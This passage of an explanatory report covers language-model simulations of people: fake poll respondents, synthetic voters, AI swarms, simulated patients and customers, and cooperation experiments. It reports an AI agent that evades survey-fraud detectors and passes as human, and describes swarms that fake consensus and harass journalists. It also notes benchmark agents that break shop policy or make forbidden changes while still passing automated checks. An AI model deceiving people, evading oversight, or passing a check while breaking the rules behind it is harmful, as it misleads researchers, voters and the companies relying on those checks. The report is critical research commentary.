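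People can fake polls without AI, though. In August 2026 an unknown organisation called Median Strategies published invented results for three American races (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026, *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*). The campaign of Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, shared a result that showed her about 12 points ahead. On the betting site Kalshi, the price of a bet on her rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of Median's post. The major poll aggregators had left the results out because Median didn't answer basic questions about its methods. But Mary Radcliffe, who screens polls for 50+1, admitted that the results might have passed screening if Median had given plausible answers.

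### Language models among the respondents

Fake respondents can also answer a genuine survey, deceiving the researchers who pay for the data and anyone who acts on the results.

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a test of an AI agent built to take surveys. The agent evaded detection and its answers looked just like a person's, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In his abstract, which appears in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

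Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that this does not show that many agents do. They distinguish a person who gets a chatbot's help with an answer, an agent that fills in a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates inside a survey company's panel with no human involved. Westwood tested an agent that was given a link. An agent in a panel would also need a credible account history, and survey companies check devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. The critics also object that nobody can verify the results because Westwood withheld the code. The objection is fair, but publishing the code would have given fraudsters a working tool. One of the critics works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants for researchers, and another used to advise it.

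Prolific also paid for the main study of how common AI answers are in online surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the share was around 16% of 400 responses. The researchers suspect that old-fashioned scripted bots produced the flagged answers, because most of them were poor, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

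Prolific's detector had earlier recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from four commercial chatbots and an agent Prolific had built, so the test doesn't show much about how well the detector would catch an agent designed to escape it. Westwood points out that outsiders can't examine the detector and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result. The study is decent evidence that crude AI answers were rare on most platforms, but weak evidence of how common convincing ones were.

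Pew's work on bogus respondents, people who click through surveys for the reward, gives a rough idea of how common AI-generated survey answers are. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed 11,114 responses to a survey that anyone could sign up for. Four trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% said they had. In all, 18% fell for at least one trap. Only 1% gave a written answer that was probably AI-generated, although Mercer notes that subtler ones may have been missed. The share may also have grown since the survey, which took place in November 2024, a year before Westwood's paper.

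Bogus respondents were hard to remove. Mercer measured the share of people who answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, which hardly any honest person would do. The share was 7% before screening and 1% after Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question. Keeping only people whose name and address matched a voter database raised it to 12%. This method excluded the people who had declined to give contact details, who made up about half the sample and were mostly genuine. Trap questions catch carelessness, so they would probably miss a capable language model, which is unlikely to say that it has been to the space station.

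Bogus survey answers distort estimates of rare behaviour the most. In April 2025 the Bible Society reported that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. It withdrew the report in March 2026 after the polling company YouGov found fraudulent responses in its data. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, which describes the withdrawal, does not attribute the responses to AI. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that church attendance in Britain is below its pre-pandemic level.

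A few fake respondents can distort a survey, especially when it measures something uncommon. Suppose 8% of real respondents go to church every month, but 5% of all respondents are fake, and 90% of the fakes say they go. The survey will then show 0.95 · 8% + 0.05 · 90%, or about 12%, and attendance will seem to have grown by half. If real respondents were evenly split on a question and 90% of the fakes gave the same answer, that answer's share would only rise from 50% to 52%.

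Polling companies can avoid most of this by choosing whom to invite. Kennedy calculates that a fraudster with five accounts might earn $30,000 a month from surveys with open sign-up. Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by post, and each person takes fewer than two surveys a month, so cheating there would bring in about $22. But this kind of recruitment costs much more, which is one reason clients look at synthetic respondents.

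### Trying out messages on simulated voters

Before the 2026 midterm elections, consultants and researchers argued over whether campaigns should use simulated focus groups. Most of the argument was about campaigns fooling themselves. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Porter (2026) imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think, and gets a reasonable-sounding answer that did not come from any voter.

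*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for political parties based on the purpose of the research, the risk of the decision and how closely the simulation is tied to real data. Novelli tells Karpas that a party shouldn't use a simulated group to learn how people make sense of politics, because it lacks the silences and embarrassment of a real discussion. When testing a message or a position, the party has to consider what happens if the simulation is wrong, so it can use one for internal brainstorming but not to decide whether to join an alliance.

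These rules protect parties from inaccurate simulations, but accurate ones are a greater risk to voters because a campaign could use them to find the version of a misleading message that works best on a particular group. GPT-4's success at picking out the more effective messages in past experiments suggests that part of this is already possible. During the 2024 British election, Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* showed campaign material to five AI personas, and four switched to a different party's candidate after reading statements from local candidates. Results from five personas are weak evidence about voters, and Ipsos recommends using personas mainly for early creative work.

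Testing messages is a normal part of politics, and a party that uses simulated voters to make an honest leaflet clearer harms no one. A message is wrong if it is false or preys on people's fears, and simulation removes one obstacle to developing such a message. Members of a real focus group, unlike simulated ones, may object to it or tell a journalist. Nobody has shown that a campaign used simulated voters to find an effective lie and then won votes with it.

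### Crowds that don't exist

Shortly before the British elections of May 2026, a video on Facebook appeared to show a presenter asking people in the street how they would vote. All but one named Reform UK. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that the whole scene was AI-generated. It gave a misleading impression of the party's popularity, although the fact-check doesn't establish how many people believed it. Unlike the fake voters in the video, a social media account run by a language model can also reply to people.

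A group of 22 researchers warned in *Science* of artificial crowds that can reply to people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms. Such a swarm would be both a task-solving and a world-simulation system, because its agents work as a team for their operator and simulate a believable population.

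The main danger they describe is false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and agreement among a hundred accounts is much stronger evidence if the accounts are independent. One operator could use a swarm to pose as a hundred independent people. A swarm could also harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life. Real users would also suffer if others dismissed them as bots.

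Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional, and past evidence gives reason for caution in predicting them. In the human-run Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI-run accounts, which are cheaper and more adaptable, might have more influence, or they might mostly reach the same few users. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, by Schroeder and Badji, still reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

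The *Science* paper proposes that platforms defend against swarms by looking continuously for suspicious coordination and submitting to public audits. This approach doesn't require anyone to rule on whether a post is true. But real protests also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a detector could lead platforms to silence the citizens it is meant to protect. The researchers therefore want safeguards on the detectors too. They don't expect to stop every swarm, so they aim to make swarms more expensive to run.

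### Accuracy helps both sides

Greater accuracy makes a simulation safer for honest users to rely on but also more useful to manipulators. Developers can't resolve this conflict by aiming for moderate accuracy, because the two groups often need different things. A council may need an accurate count of the residents who oppose a tax, while a manipulator needs to know only which of a hundred messages works best, and loses little if the choice is wrong. Ranking messages seems easier for current models than estimating such counts, so they may become good enough for manipulation before they are reliable enough for policy.

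Artificial crowds depend even less on accurate simulation. Researchers had language models answer audience questions from the British debate programme *Question Time* in the style of the real panellists. 404 Media reports that a representative sample of 948 people in the UK judged the imitations more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. Imitations that seem more authentic than the real answers are, strictly speaking, poor simulations, but they could still deceive people.

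If language models posing as survey respondents answered exactly as the missing people would have, they wouldn't shift the averages. They would only make the sample look bigger than it was, and they would be very hard to detect.

Deliberately keeping simulations inaccurate would therefore hurt honest users and do little against fake crowds. It makes more sense to restrict particular uses, such as testing messages on simulated copies of identifiable people. However, a campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could ignore such limits.

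### Consent for a digital twin

Novelli considers digital twins of individual voters both the most accurate and the most legally problematic option for a campaign, because each twin copies a voter using everything the builder knows about that person. A simulated population that matches only the statistics of the electorate avoids much of the legal problem.

People who agree to take a survey may not expect their answers to be used to build a simulated copy of them that answers more questions. Courtright's *Code in Action* applies the code of the Insights Association, an American trade body for market research, to this case. Using survey data to build synthetic respondents may be a material change from the original purpose, and if it is, researchers need participants' consent. Consent forms should mention modelling and simulation in plain language. Where older forms don't, researchers should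 consider carefully whether they can use the data at all.

Courtright also wants researchers to minimise and anonymise the data, and to check whether a model's answers could identify anyone. This conflicts with using the personal detail that makes a twin good. The two-hour interviews behind the 1,052 simulated Americans began with each person's life story, and a neighbour could recognise someone from that story even with the name removed.

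A twin also takes away survey participants' right to refuse any question and leave at any time, which is part of the ethics code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). It will answer questions about abortion or debt that the person it simulates would have refused. A correct answer reveals something private, while a wrong one, which is common for individuals, may lead someone to treat the person according to a view they don't hold. Consent to the first interview doesn't settle who may question the twin later, or whether the person can have it deleted.

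### The case for simulated people, and the rules so far

Much of the everyday use of simulated respondents deceives nobody. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues on an AAPOR task force, discusses several uses, including testing a questionnaire before it goes out. Such a test can reveal, for example, that a wrong instruction makes people skip a question they should answer. The model doesn't have to resemble the public for this purpose, because the fault is in the questionnaire.

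Defenders also value being able to ask follow-up questions. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* adds that models can provide more data on groups too small to poll, though later tests found them especially unreliable for such groups. The strongest argument is that simulations allow experiments that would be dangerous with real people. A researcher could study how a false rumour about polling stations spreads, and which correction stops it, without keeping any voters at home. The researcher would still need to test a correction on people, but only the most promising one.

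Honest groups probably couldn't fight malicious swarms with swarms of their own. Schroeder and colleagues point out that such groups can't use deception or impersonation, and that outrage often spreads better than careful argument.

The professional rules focus on labelling. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, defines respondents as human beings. Researchers must identify AI-generated cases, explain how they produced them and report the number of human responses. They should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". Under this rule, Aaru's maternal health figures could not have been called either. The rule is less clear for the mixed sample of 373 people and 114 agents, because most of the data came from people, but researchers would still have to tell readers that some participants were not human.

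Gallup, which is testing simulated responses, promises never to describe them in language that implies it measured real people. 50+1 excludes simulated responses and samples that mix people and models from its averages, even though it expects simulations to become much more accurate.

AAPOR can investigate complaints about breaches of its code, but this cannot replace a law. The United States has no federal law on AI in elections, as Bode and Groome (2026) note in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, and the political scientist Lia Merivaki advises state and local governments to make their own rules. Labelling also covers only what people publish. A party that tests a hundred messages on simulated voters and sends the best one to real voters has published no poll, so it has nothing to label.

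## Systems that solve tasks by simulating people

A campaign that tests messages on simulated voters is using simulation to complete a task. Developers of ordinary products do this too, and they combine simulation with task-solving in three main ways. First, one software platform can offer both. Second, a simulated world can train or test an agent meant for real work, such as a customer service agent that practises on simulated customers. Third, people can act directly on a simulation's result, as when a city council adopts a tax because few simulated residents objected. The two uses remain separate on a shared platform, but in the second and third cases, errors in how the simulation represents people can lead to errors in the agent's work or in the decision.

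### One platform for both

AgentVerse is a clear example of a shared platform because the toolkit can start either a brainstorming team or a simulated classroom. OpenBMB, which developed it, suggests using the task-solving half for software development and consulting, and the simulation half for games and research on social behaviour. OpenBMB tested the task-solving half by comparing groups of agents with single agents at reasoning, coding and using tools. Good results on those tasks don't show that the simulated classroom resembles a real one, but the team doesn't need a realistic classroom to do its work.

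*Synergistic Simulations* (Sprigler, Drobek and colleagues, 2024) used one small framework to simulate both two roommates in a studio flat and a team of programmers. The programmers failed at easy and medium coding exercises, probably in part because the software never ran their code. The roommates, whose only instruction was to live together, came closer to useful work. One, an accountant, suggested a spreadsheet for the household bills, and the other, an engineer, began to program it. Sprigler and colleagues compare this favourably with people who forget to pay their bills. Such diligence is useful in a team that has to complete tasks, but it is a reason to doubt that the simulated flatmates behave like real ones.

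### Training doctors on simulated patients

*Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai et al., 2024) describes a simulated hospital in which language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. The simulation is meant to train the doctor agents without the expense of having people label medical records.

The software creates a patient by first picking a disease, such as shingles, and looking it up in a medical knowledge base drawn from an online encyclopedia. A language model then invents a patient who fits the disease. One such patient, Kenneth Morgan, is 55, because shingles is more common after 50, and his skin is red, painful and blistered. The model also writes his medical history and test reports, and another agent checks that the record agrees with the knowledge base.

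The doctor agent sees the record but not the disease. It chooses tests, makes a diagnosis and recommends a treatment, usually from a list of options common in its department. The underlying model never changes, so everything the agent learns goes into two stores of text. After a correct decision, the software saves the case. After a wrong one, the agent compares its decision with the correct one and writes a rule for avoiding the mistake. The software keeps the rule only if it then leads to correct answers. For each new patient, the software retrieves the most similar cases and the most relevant rules and adds them to the prompt.

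The hospital has 21 departments with patients, covering 339 diseases. The doctor agents trained on 20,000 simulated patients in each department and were then evaluated on 200 new ones. Their diagnoses were correct 76.98% of the time before training and 95.31% afterwards. Their accuracy in choosing medical tests rose from 66.14% to 98.76%, and in psychiatry from 23.5% to 99.5%.

The new patients came from the same generator and knowledge base as the old ones, so the doctor agents may have partly learned how the generator describes a disease and which test counts as correct. An error in the knowledge base would also go unnoticed, because it would affect both the patient's symptoms and the "correct" diagnosis, and the software would reward a doctor agent for repeating it.

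### From simulated patients to exam questions

To find out whether the training helps outside the simulation, Li and colleagues tested the doctor agents on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. They compared the agents with the same models answering directly and with Medprompt, the best competing method.

| Model (none is current) | Answering directly | With Medprompt | Trained in the hospital |
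|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.29% | 73.76% | 74.31% |
| GPT-4 | 78.16% | 89.47% | 89.71% |
| GPT-4o | 88.22% | 91.52% | 92.22% |
| o1-preview | 95.05% | 95.36% | 96.15% |

The trained agents did best with every model, so something useful did carry over. But they beat Medprompt by less than one percentage point each time, and their lead over answering directly shrank from 16 points with the weakest model to about one with the strongest.

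Simulated patients don't account for all of the improvement either, because the doctor agents also "read" in their spare time. A language model turns medical documents into multiple-choice questions, the same format as MedQA, and the software adds these to the saved cases. Eleven further departments, including anatomy and pharmacology, have no patients, so their agents learn only this way. On questions about respiratory disease, accuracy generally rose as the agent treated more patients, which suggests that the patients did help. Li and colleagues also tested the agents without the saved cases and without the rules, but the saved cases come from both patients and reading, so these tests don't separate the effects of the two.

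These results do not show how the agents would treat a real patient. An exam question contains the facts its writer thought relevant, and one of the listed answers is right. A patient with chest pain may call it indigestion, forget to mention a medicine, or have two diseases at once. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey that covers several simulated hospitals, warns that success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity.

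Medical schools already use people trained to play patients so that students can practise. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024) describes language models in this role and reports that they sometimes fall short of people, for instance when a doctor asks an unfamiliar or trick question. A doctor agent that practises on such patients may gain little from asking an unusual question, even when a real patient's answer would have settled the diagnosis.

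Scores also vary widely between simulated hospitals. In *OpenHospital* (2026), diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34% over 22 rounds of training, far below the 95% in the older hospital. The two hospitals differ in too many ways for these scores to show which has the better doctors. Each score depends on the patients as well as the doctor agent, so neither measures the doctor's skill alone.

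### A model plays the customer

Customer service agents interact with simulated people mainly in tests. A simulated user is a model that plays the customer while another agent is tested or trained. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline.

In one task, the customer model has a hidden instruction to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves the most money. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the shop's database, but it has to find out what Mei wants by talking to her. When she ends the conversation, the software checks whether the database is in the one correct final state, in which only the bottle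 is being sent back. It also checks whether the agent told her both amounts she could save, $54.04 and $41.64.

This is quick and cheap. In 2024 a conversation cost about 61 cents, and a developer could repeat it as often as necessary. Repetition matters because an agent that usually handles a request correctly may still fail some of the customers who make it. Yao and colleagues measure the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, they estimate this chance as the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all the attempts. For an agent that succeeded in six of eight attempts, the estimated chance is 75% for one success and 54% for two in a row (6 · 5 / (8 · 7)). GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task eight times in a row was below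 25%. Newer models score much higher.

The check covers only part of an agent's conduct. An agent that sends back the bottle without asking Mei to confirm has broken the shop's policy, but it still passes because the database ends up the same as if it had asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The simulated customer also varies less across repeated attempts than real customers would, since the same model plays Mei from the same instruction every time.

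A later version, τ²-bench, adds technical support for phones. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer also has tools in these tasks, so the agent can't fix everything itself and must sometimes guide the customer through a repair. The same paper covers training agents in conversations with users through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. A simulated customer's habits matter even more in training than in a test. If simulated customers always give their order number in the first message, the agent never needs to learn to ask for it.

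### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks from τ-bench and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The agent helping the customer was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose models. The table uses GPT-4o as an example of how a simulated customer's messages differ from a person's.

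| | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Simulated customers also tend to give all their details at once, and they redirect the conversation politely where a person might complain that the agent is being ridiculous. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people, but apparently because those models were bad at following their instructions. In a small trial with GPT-5-mini, a prompt that used the study's findings to make the simulator behave more like a person made some habits more human but lowered its overall resemblance to people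 from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

Simulated customers are also generous when they rate the service afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and reported being more willing to use it again. The automatic database check also differed from people's judgments. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had marked as successes. People can be wrong, since a customer can't see the database and may believe the agent made a refund when it didn't, but the software can also reject a reasonable solution that its designers hadn't thought of.

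A smaller study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then chose eighteen tasks, three at each of six success rates with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%. The agent averaged 50% on these tasks with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants. The averages were close because larger errors at particular success rates partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, but with only 39.0% on those it had solved 60% of the time.

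Part of that pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They sorted them by the agent's results over five runs, and if the agent failed a task all five times, its success rate on that task could only stay the same or rise when tested again. The differences between groups of people don't have this problem. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that wouldn't show up in a test with one simulated customer.

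Simulated and real conversations also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures, but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer more often caused the failure, for instance by misunderstanding something. A company that studies only simulated failures might keep improving how its agent uses the database when customers mostly need the agent to notice their misunderstandings.

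The people in both studies were also role-playing, since they followed written instructions and had no money at stake. Someone whose own flight has just been cancelled may be less patient than a paid volunteer, so these studies may understate the difference.

### Choosing between a team and a single agent

Simulated customers can also help a company decide what to build. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) used them to compare a team of agents with a single agent. Kim and colleagues had found that, on tasks without a user, a team tends to help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt if it succeeds more often. Yang and Shi tested whether this rule also holds in customer service.

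The study covered about 7,950 conversations on τ²-bench, with six models and tasks from an airline, a shop and a phone company. GPT-5.2 normally played the customer. The study compared a single agent with a team of three, in which a lead agent talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database, and a third gave advice on policy. All three used the same model as the single agent. They shared a token budget about four times what a fairly long conversation with the single agent required.

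The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, which covers 12 combinations, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). It was 13 and 22 points lower in the two combinations where the rule clearly predicted a benefit. Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the average gap. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit for the three combinations with the weakest single agents, the team matched the single agent in two of them, in one case using 5.5 times as many tokens.

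A policy adviser should at least prevent forbidden changes to the database. The single agents made wrongful changes in 55 of 1,950 conversations and the teams in 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This team had a serious handicap, though. Its lead agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the lead agent's requested changes exactly as specified. Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90% in advance and report the shortfall. Showing the lead agent the descriptions raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the main experiment with this change. The study is good evidence against this particular team, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

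The result may also depend on which model plays the customer. Yang and Shi repeated three of the airline comparisons with GPT-4.1 in that role. Two hardly changed, but the tie became a 10-point lead for the team. The shift was about 7 points, which could be due to chance. Even so, the choice of simulated customer might have determined whether a company that tested only this combination built a team or a single agent.

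Yang and Shi recommend a single agent as the default. A comparison like theirs is safer to act on than a raw success rate, as long as easy simulated customers help the single agent and the team equally. Real people reveal their wishes bit by bit, which could require even more planning from a team, but they may also make more forbidden requests for an adviser to catch. The simulation can't show which effect is larger.

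### How an error in the simulation reaches the customer

Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of cooperative customers and 50% of uncooperative ones. In the test, 90% of the simulated customers cooperate, so the measured success rate is 0.9 · 90% + 0.1 · 50%, or 86%. But only 60% of real customers cooperate, so the real rate is 0.6 · 90% + 0.4 · 50%, or 74%.

The agent is the same in both cases. If the company requires 80% for release, the agent passes the test but falls below 80% in use. Of 10,000 customers, 2,600 don't get the right result, instead of the 1,400 the company expected. Some of them may lose a refund or a seat on a flight, which would make the simulation's validity error a safety error too.

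The gap between the two rates is the difference in the share of cooperative customers multiplied by the difference in the agent's success with the two groups:

(0.9 − 0.6) · (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.12

The company can therefore shrink the gap by making the simulated customers more realistic, or by improving the agent until it handles both groups equally well, at which point the mix no longer matters.

The error can also change which agent looks best. Here the first agent has a rival that does slightly worse with cooperative customers and much better with the others:

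| | First agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative customers | 90% | 84% |
| Uncooperative customers | 50% | 70% |
| Simulated mix (90% cooperative) | 86% | 82.6% |
| Real mix (60% cooperative) | 74% | 78.4% |

The first agent does better on the test, but the rival would serve real customers better. The first agent is the right choice only if more than about 77% of customers cooperate.

Training an agent on the simulated mix of customers introduces the same bias, because it puts far too little weight on uncooperative customers, with whom the agent most needs to improve. A one-point gain in success with cooperative customers raises the average reward nine times as much as a one-point gain with uncooperative ones. With the mix of customers in real service, it would raise the average only one and a half times as much.

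If the company knows that 60% of its customers cooperate, it can weight its test results accordingly and get 74% without running a new simulation. This requires enough uncooperative simulated customers. Only 20 of the 200 are uncooperative, so the 50% result for them has a typical sampling error of about 11 points. It makes more sense to simulate equal numbers of both types and weight the results afterwards. Weighting corrects only the mix of customers. If the simulated customers who are meant to be difficult are still too polite, the 50% is itself too high.

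### What a hybrid has to show

A system that solves tasks by simulating people needs evidence about both the agent and the simulated people, but the simulated people only need to resemble real ones in ways that affect the agent's success. For example, when a simulated customer requests a refund, its politeness may not matter, but when it mentions the order number may determine whether the agent finds the right order.

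How realistic the simulation needs to be also depends on the claim. If an agent grants a forbidden refund to an extremely persistent simulated customer, the company has found a real fault as long as some real customer could behave that way, however rare such customers are. But to claim that the agent serves 86% of customers correctly, the company needs simulated customers who are difficult as often as real ones, and in the same ways.

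Checking the two parts separately is still not enough, because a simulator may resemble people closely on average yet differ from them exactly where the agent is weak. Only a trial of the agent with people can rule this out. Zhou and colleagues suggest a manageable version, in which developers compare agents broadly on simulated users and then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. Developers should report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. They should also use different conversations to improve the simulator and to evaluate it, since otherwise it may only have learned to imitate the people in the test. In medicine, such a trial would have to begin with human doctors supervising, because a failed test could harm a patient.

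Agent Hospital is both a task-solving and a world-simulation system, so the distinction is of little use for classifying it as a whole, but it helps in evaluating the parts. A rate of 95% correct diagnoses is evidence about the doctor agents, not about how realistic their patients are. The distinction also helps developers decide what to repair. If an agent fails with both real customers and difficult simulated ones, they can start by repairing the agent. If it fails only with real customers, they also need to repair the simulation, or the next agent will pass the same test and fail in the same way.

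## What controlled populations show about AI systems themselves

Some researchers build a simulated world to study the agents in it, which changes what counts as an error. If simulated customers are always polite, that is a fault when a company is using them to test its service agent, but a finding when a researcher is studying how language models treat one another. In the researcher's case, the customer persona is the likely source of error, because the model may be polite only when it plays a customer. The experiment with AI consultancies was a study of this kind, because its conclusions were about Claude even though its agents had human job titles.

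### One fishing village, two readings

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used GovSim, a platform that has had several successors, to simulate five fishermen who share a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts twelve months.

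If the stock is *h*, the most the village can take without shrinking it is the largest catch *x* for which

2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*

This is half the stock, so the five can take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 each. Taking slightly more is enough to deplete the stock. If each takes 12 tons a month, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons they would take in the third.

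Piatti and colleagues also presented the same arithmetic as a story about shepherds sharing a pasture and as one about factory owners sharing a river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 53% of its runs. Eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison failed to do so in any run.

The agents all had human roles, so a dead lake could be evidence about people or about language models. Researchers would need to know how people behave in the same game before drawing conclusions about people, and they would need to rule out the role and the wording as causes before drawing conclusions about models.

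| Change to the experiment | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Remove the persona, so that "agents" draw on a "resource" | Whether the model was acting out a story about fishermen |
| Swap the model | Whether the result belongs to one model or to many |
| Reword the task but keep the arithmetic | Whether the result depends on the description |
| Change the incentives, for example by letting fish recover faster | Whether agents respond to what is at stake or follow a habit |

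Changing the model or the wording of the scenario made a large difference in GovSim. The models did better with fish than with sheep or a polluted river, possibly because the other two scenarios require tracking two quantities. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishing scenario and added one in which agents sharing a house have to remove rubbish instead of taking fish. They also put different models in the same village and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to fish more sustainably.

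Much of the overfishing seems to come from miscalculation rather than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked single agents how much to catch, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and models that were better at working out the limit sustained their fish stocks longer. The cause matters for safety because it determines whether agents need to be told the limit or need someone to enforce it.

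One remedy that Piatti and colleagues tried was based on a question from moral philosophy, "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, and survival time rose by four months on average. But that amount was the sustainable limit, so the agents may have benefited more from the number than from the moral reasoning. Talking helped too, since agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% more.

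### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a later version of the fishery in which five agents govern themselves by writing laws as short computer programs, testing them on a copy of the world and voting on them. An agent that can't meet its need for seven units a round drops out permanently. The eight models include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are newer than GovSim's but no longer the latest.

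When fish were plentiful, laws the agents made themselves raised the share of runs in which the community lasted and nobody starved, from 52.5% to 75%. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed five agents, the laws raised the share only from zero to 2.5%. The agents often proposed exiling a member, which would have reduced the demand for fish, but then voted the proposal down.

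Two changes each raised success in the starving fishery to 27.5%, or eleven runs out of forty. One let the models reason at greater length, and in all eleven successful runs the agents had exiled members. The other gave the community a treasury of 100 units, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five members stayed. The success rate doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts a run as a success as long as nobody starves, even if the community has exiled some of its members.

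Rehm's rewording tests make it hard to say how willing any of these models is to sacrifice a member. The same exile law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be exiled, and 55% when the removal would come only in a future crisis. Agents approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time, depending on which single sentence Rehm added to the ballot. A developer who had tried only one of those sentences could have reported that the model was selfless or that it was selfish, depending on the sentence.

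Better reasoning doesn't reliably make agents more cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which members of a group could pay to punish those who contributed nothing. Reasoning models avoided paying and relied on others' contributions more often than other models did. In GovSim the hard part is working out the sustainable limit, so a better reasoner has an advantage. Where an agent gains by letting others contribute, a better reasoner may notice this sooner. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of a shared energy supply, accordingly favours evaluations that specify the setting over ones that treat cooperation as a fixed property of a model.

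### How groups settle on a name

Some experiments don't give agents human roles. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) state that their agents do not stand in for people. They used the naming game, which researchers had earlier run with human volunteers. Each round pairs two of the 24 agents at random, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. The prompt calls the agents "Player 1" and "Player 2" without identifying them as humans or AI, and it doesn't mention a group.

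With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15, which is not very surprising because agents earned points for matching. More interestingly, some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models.

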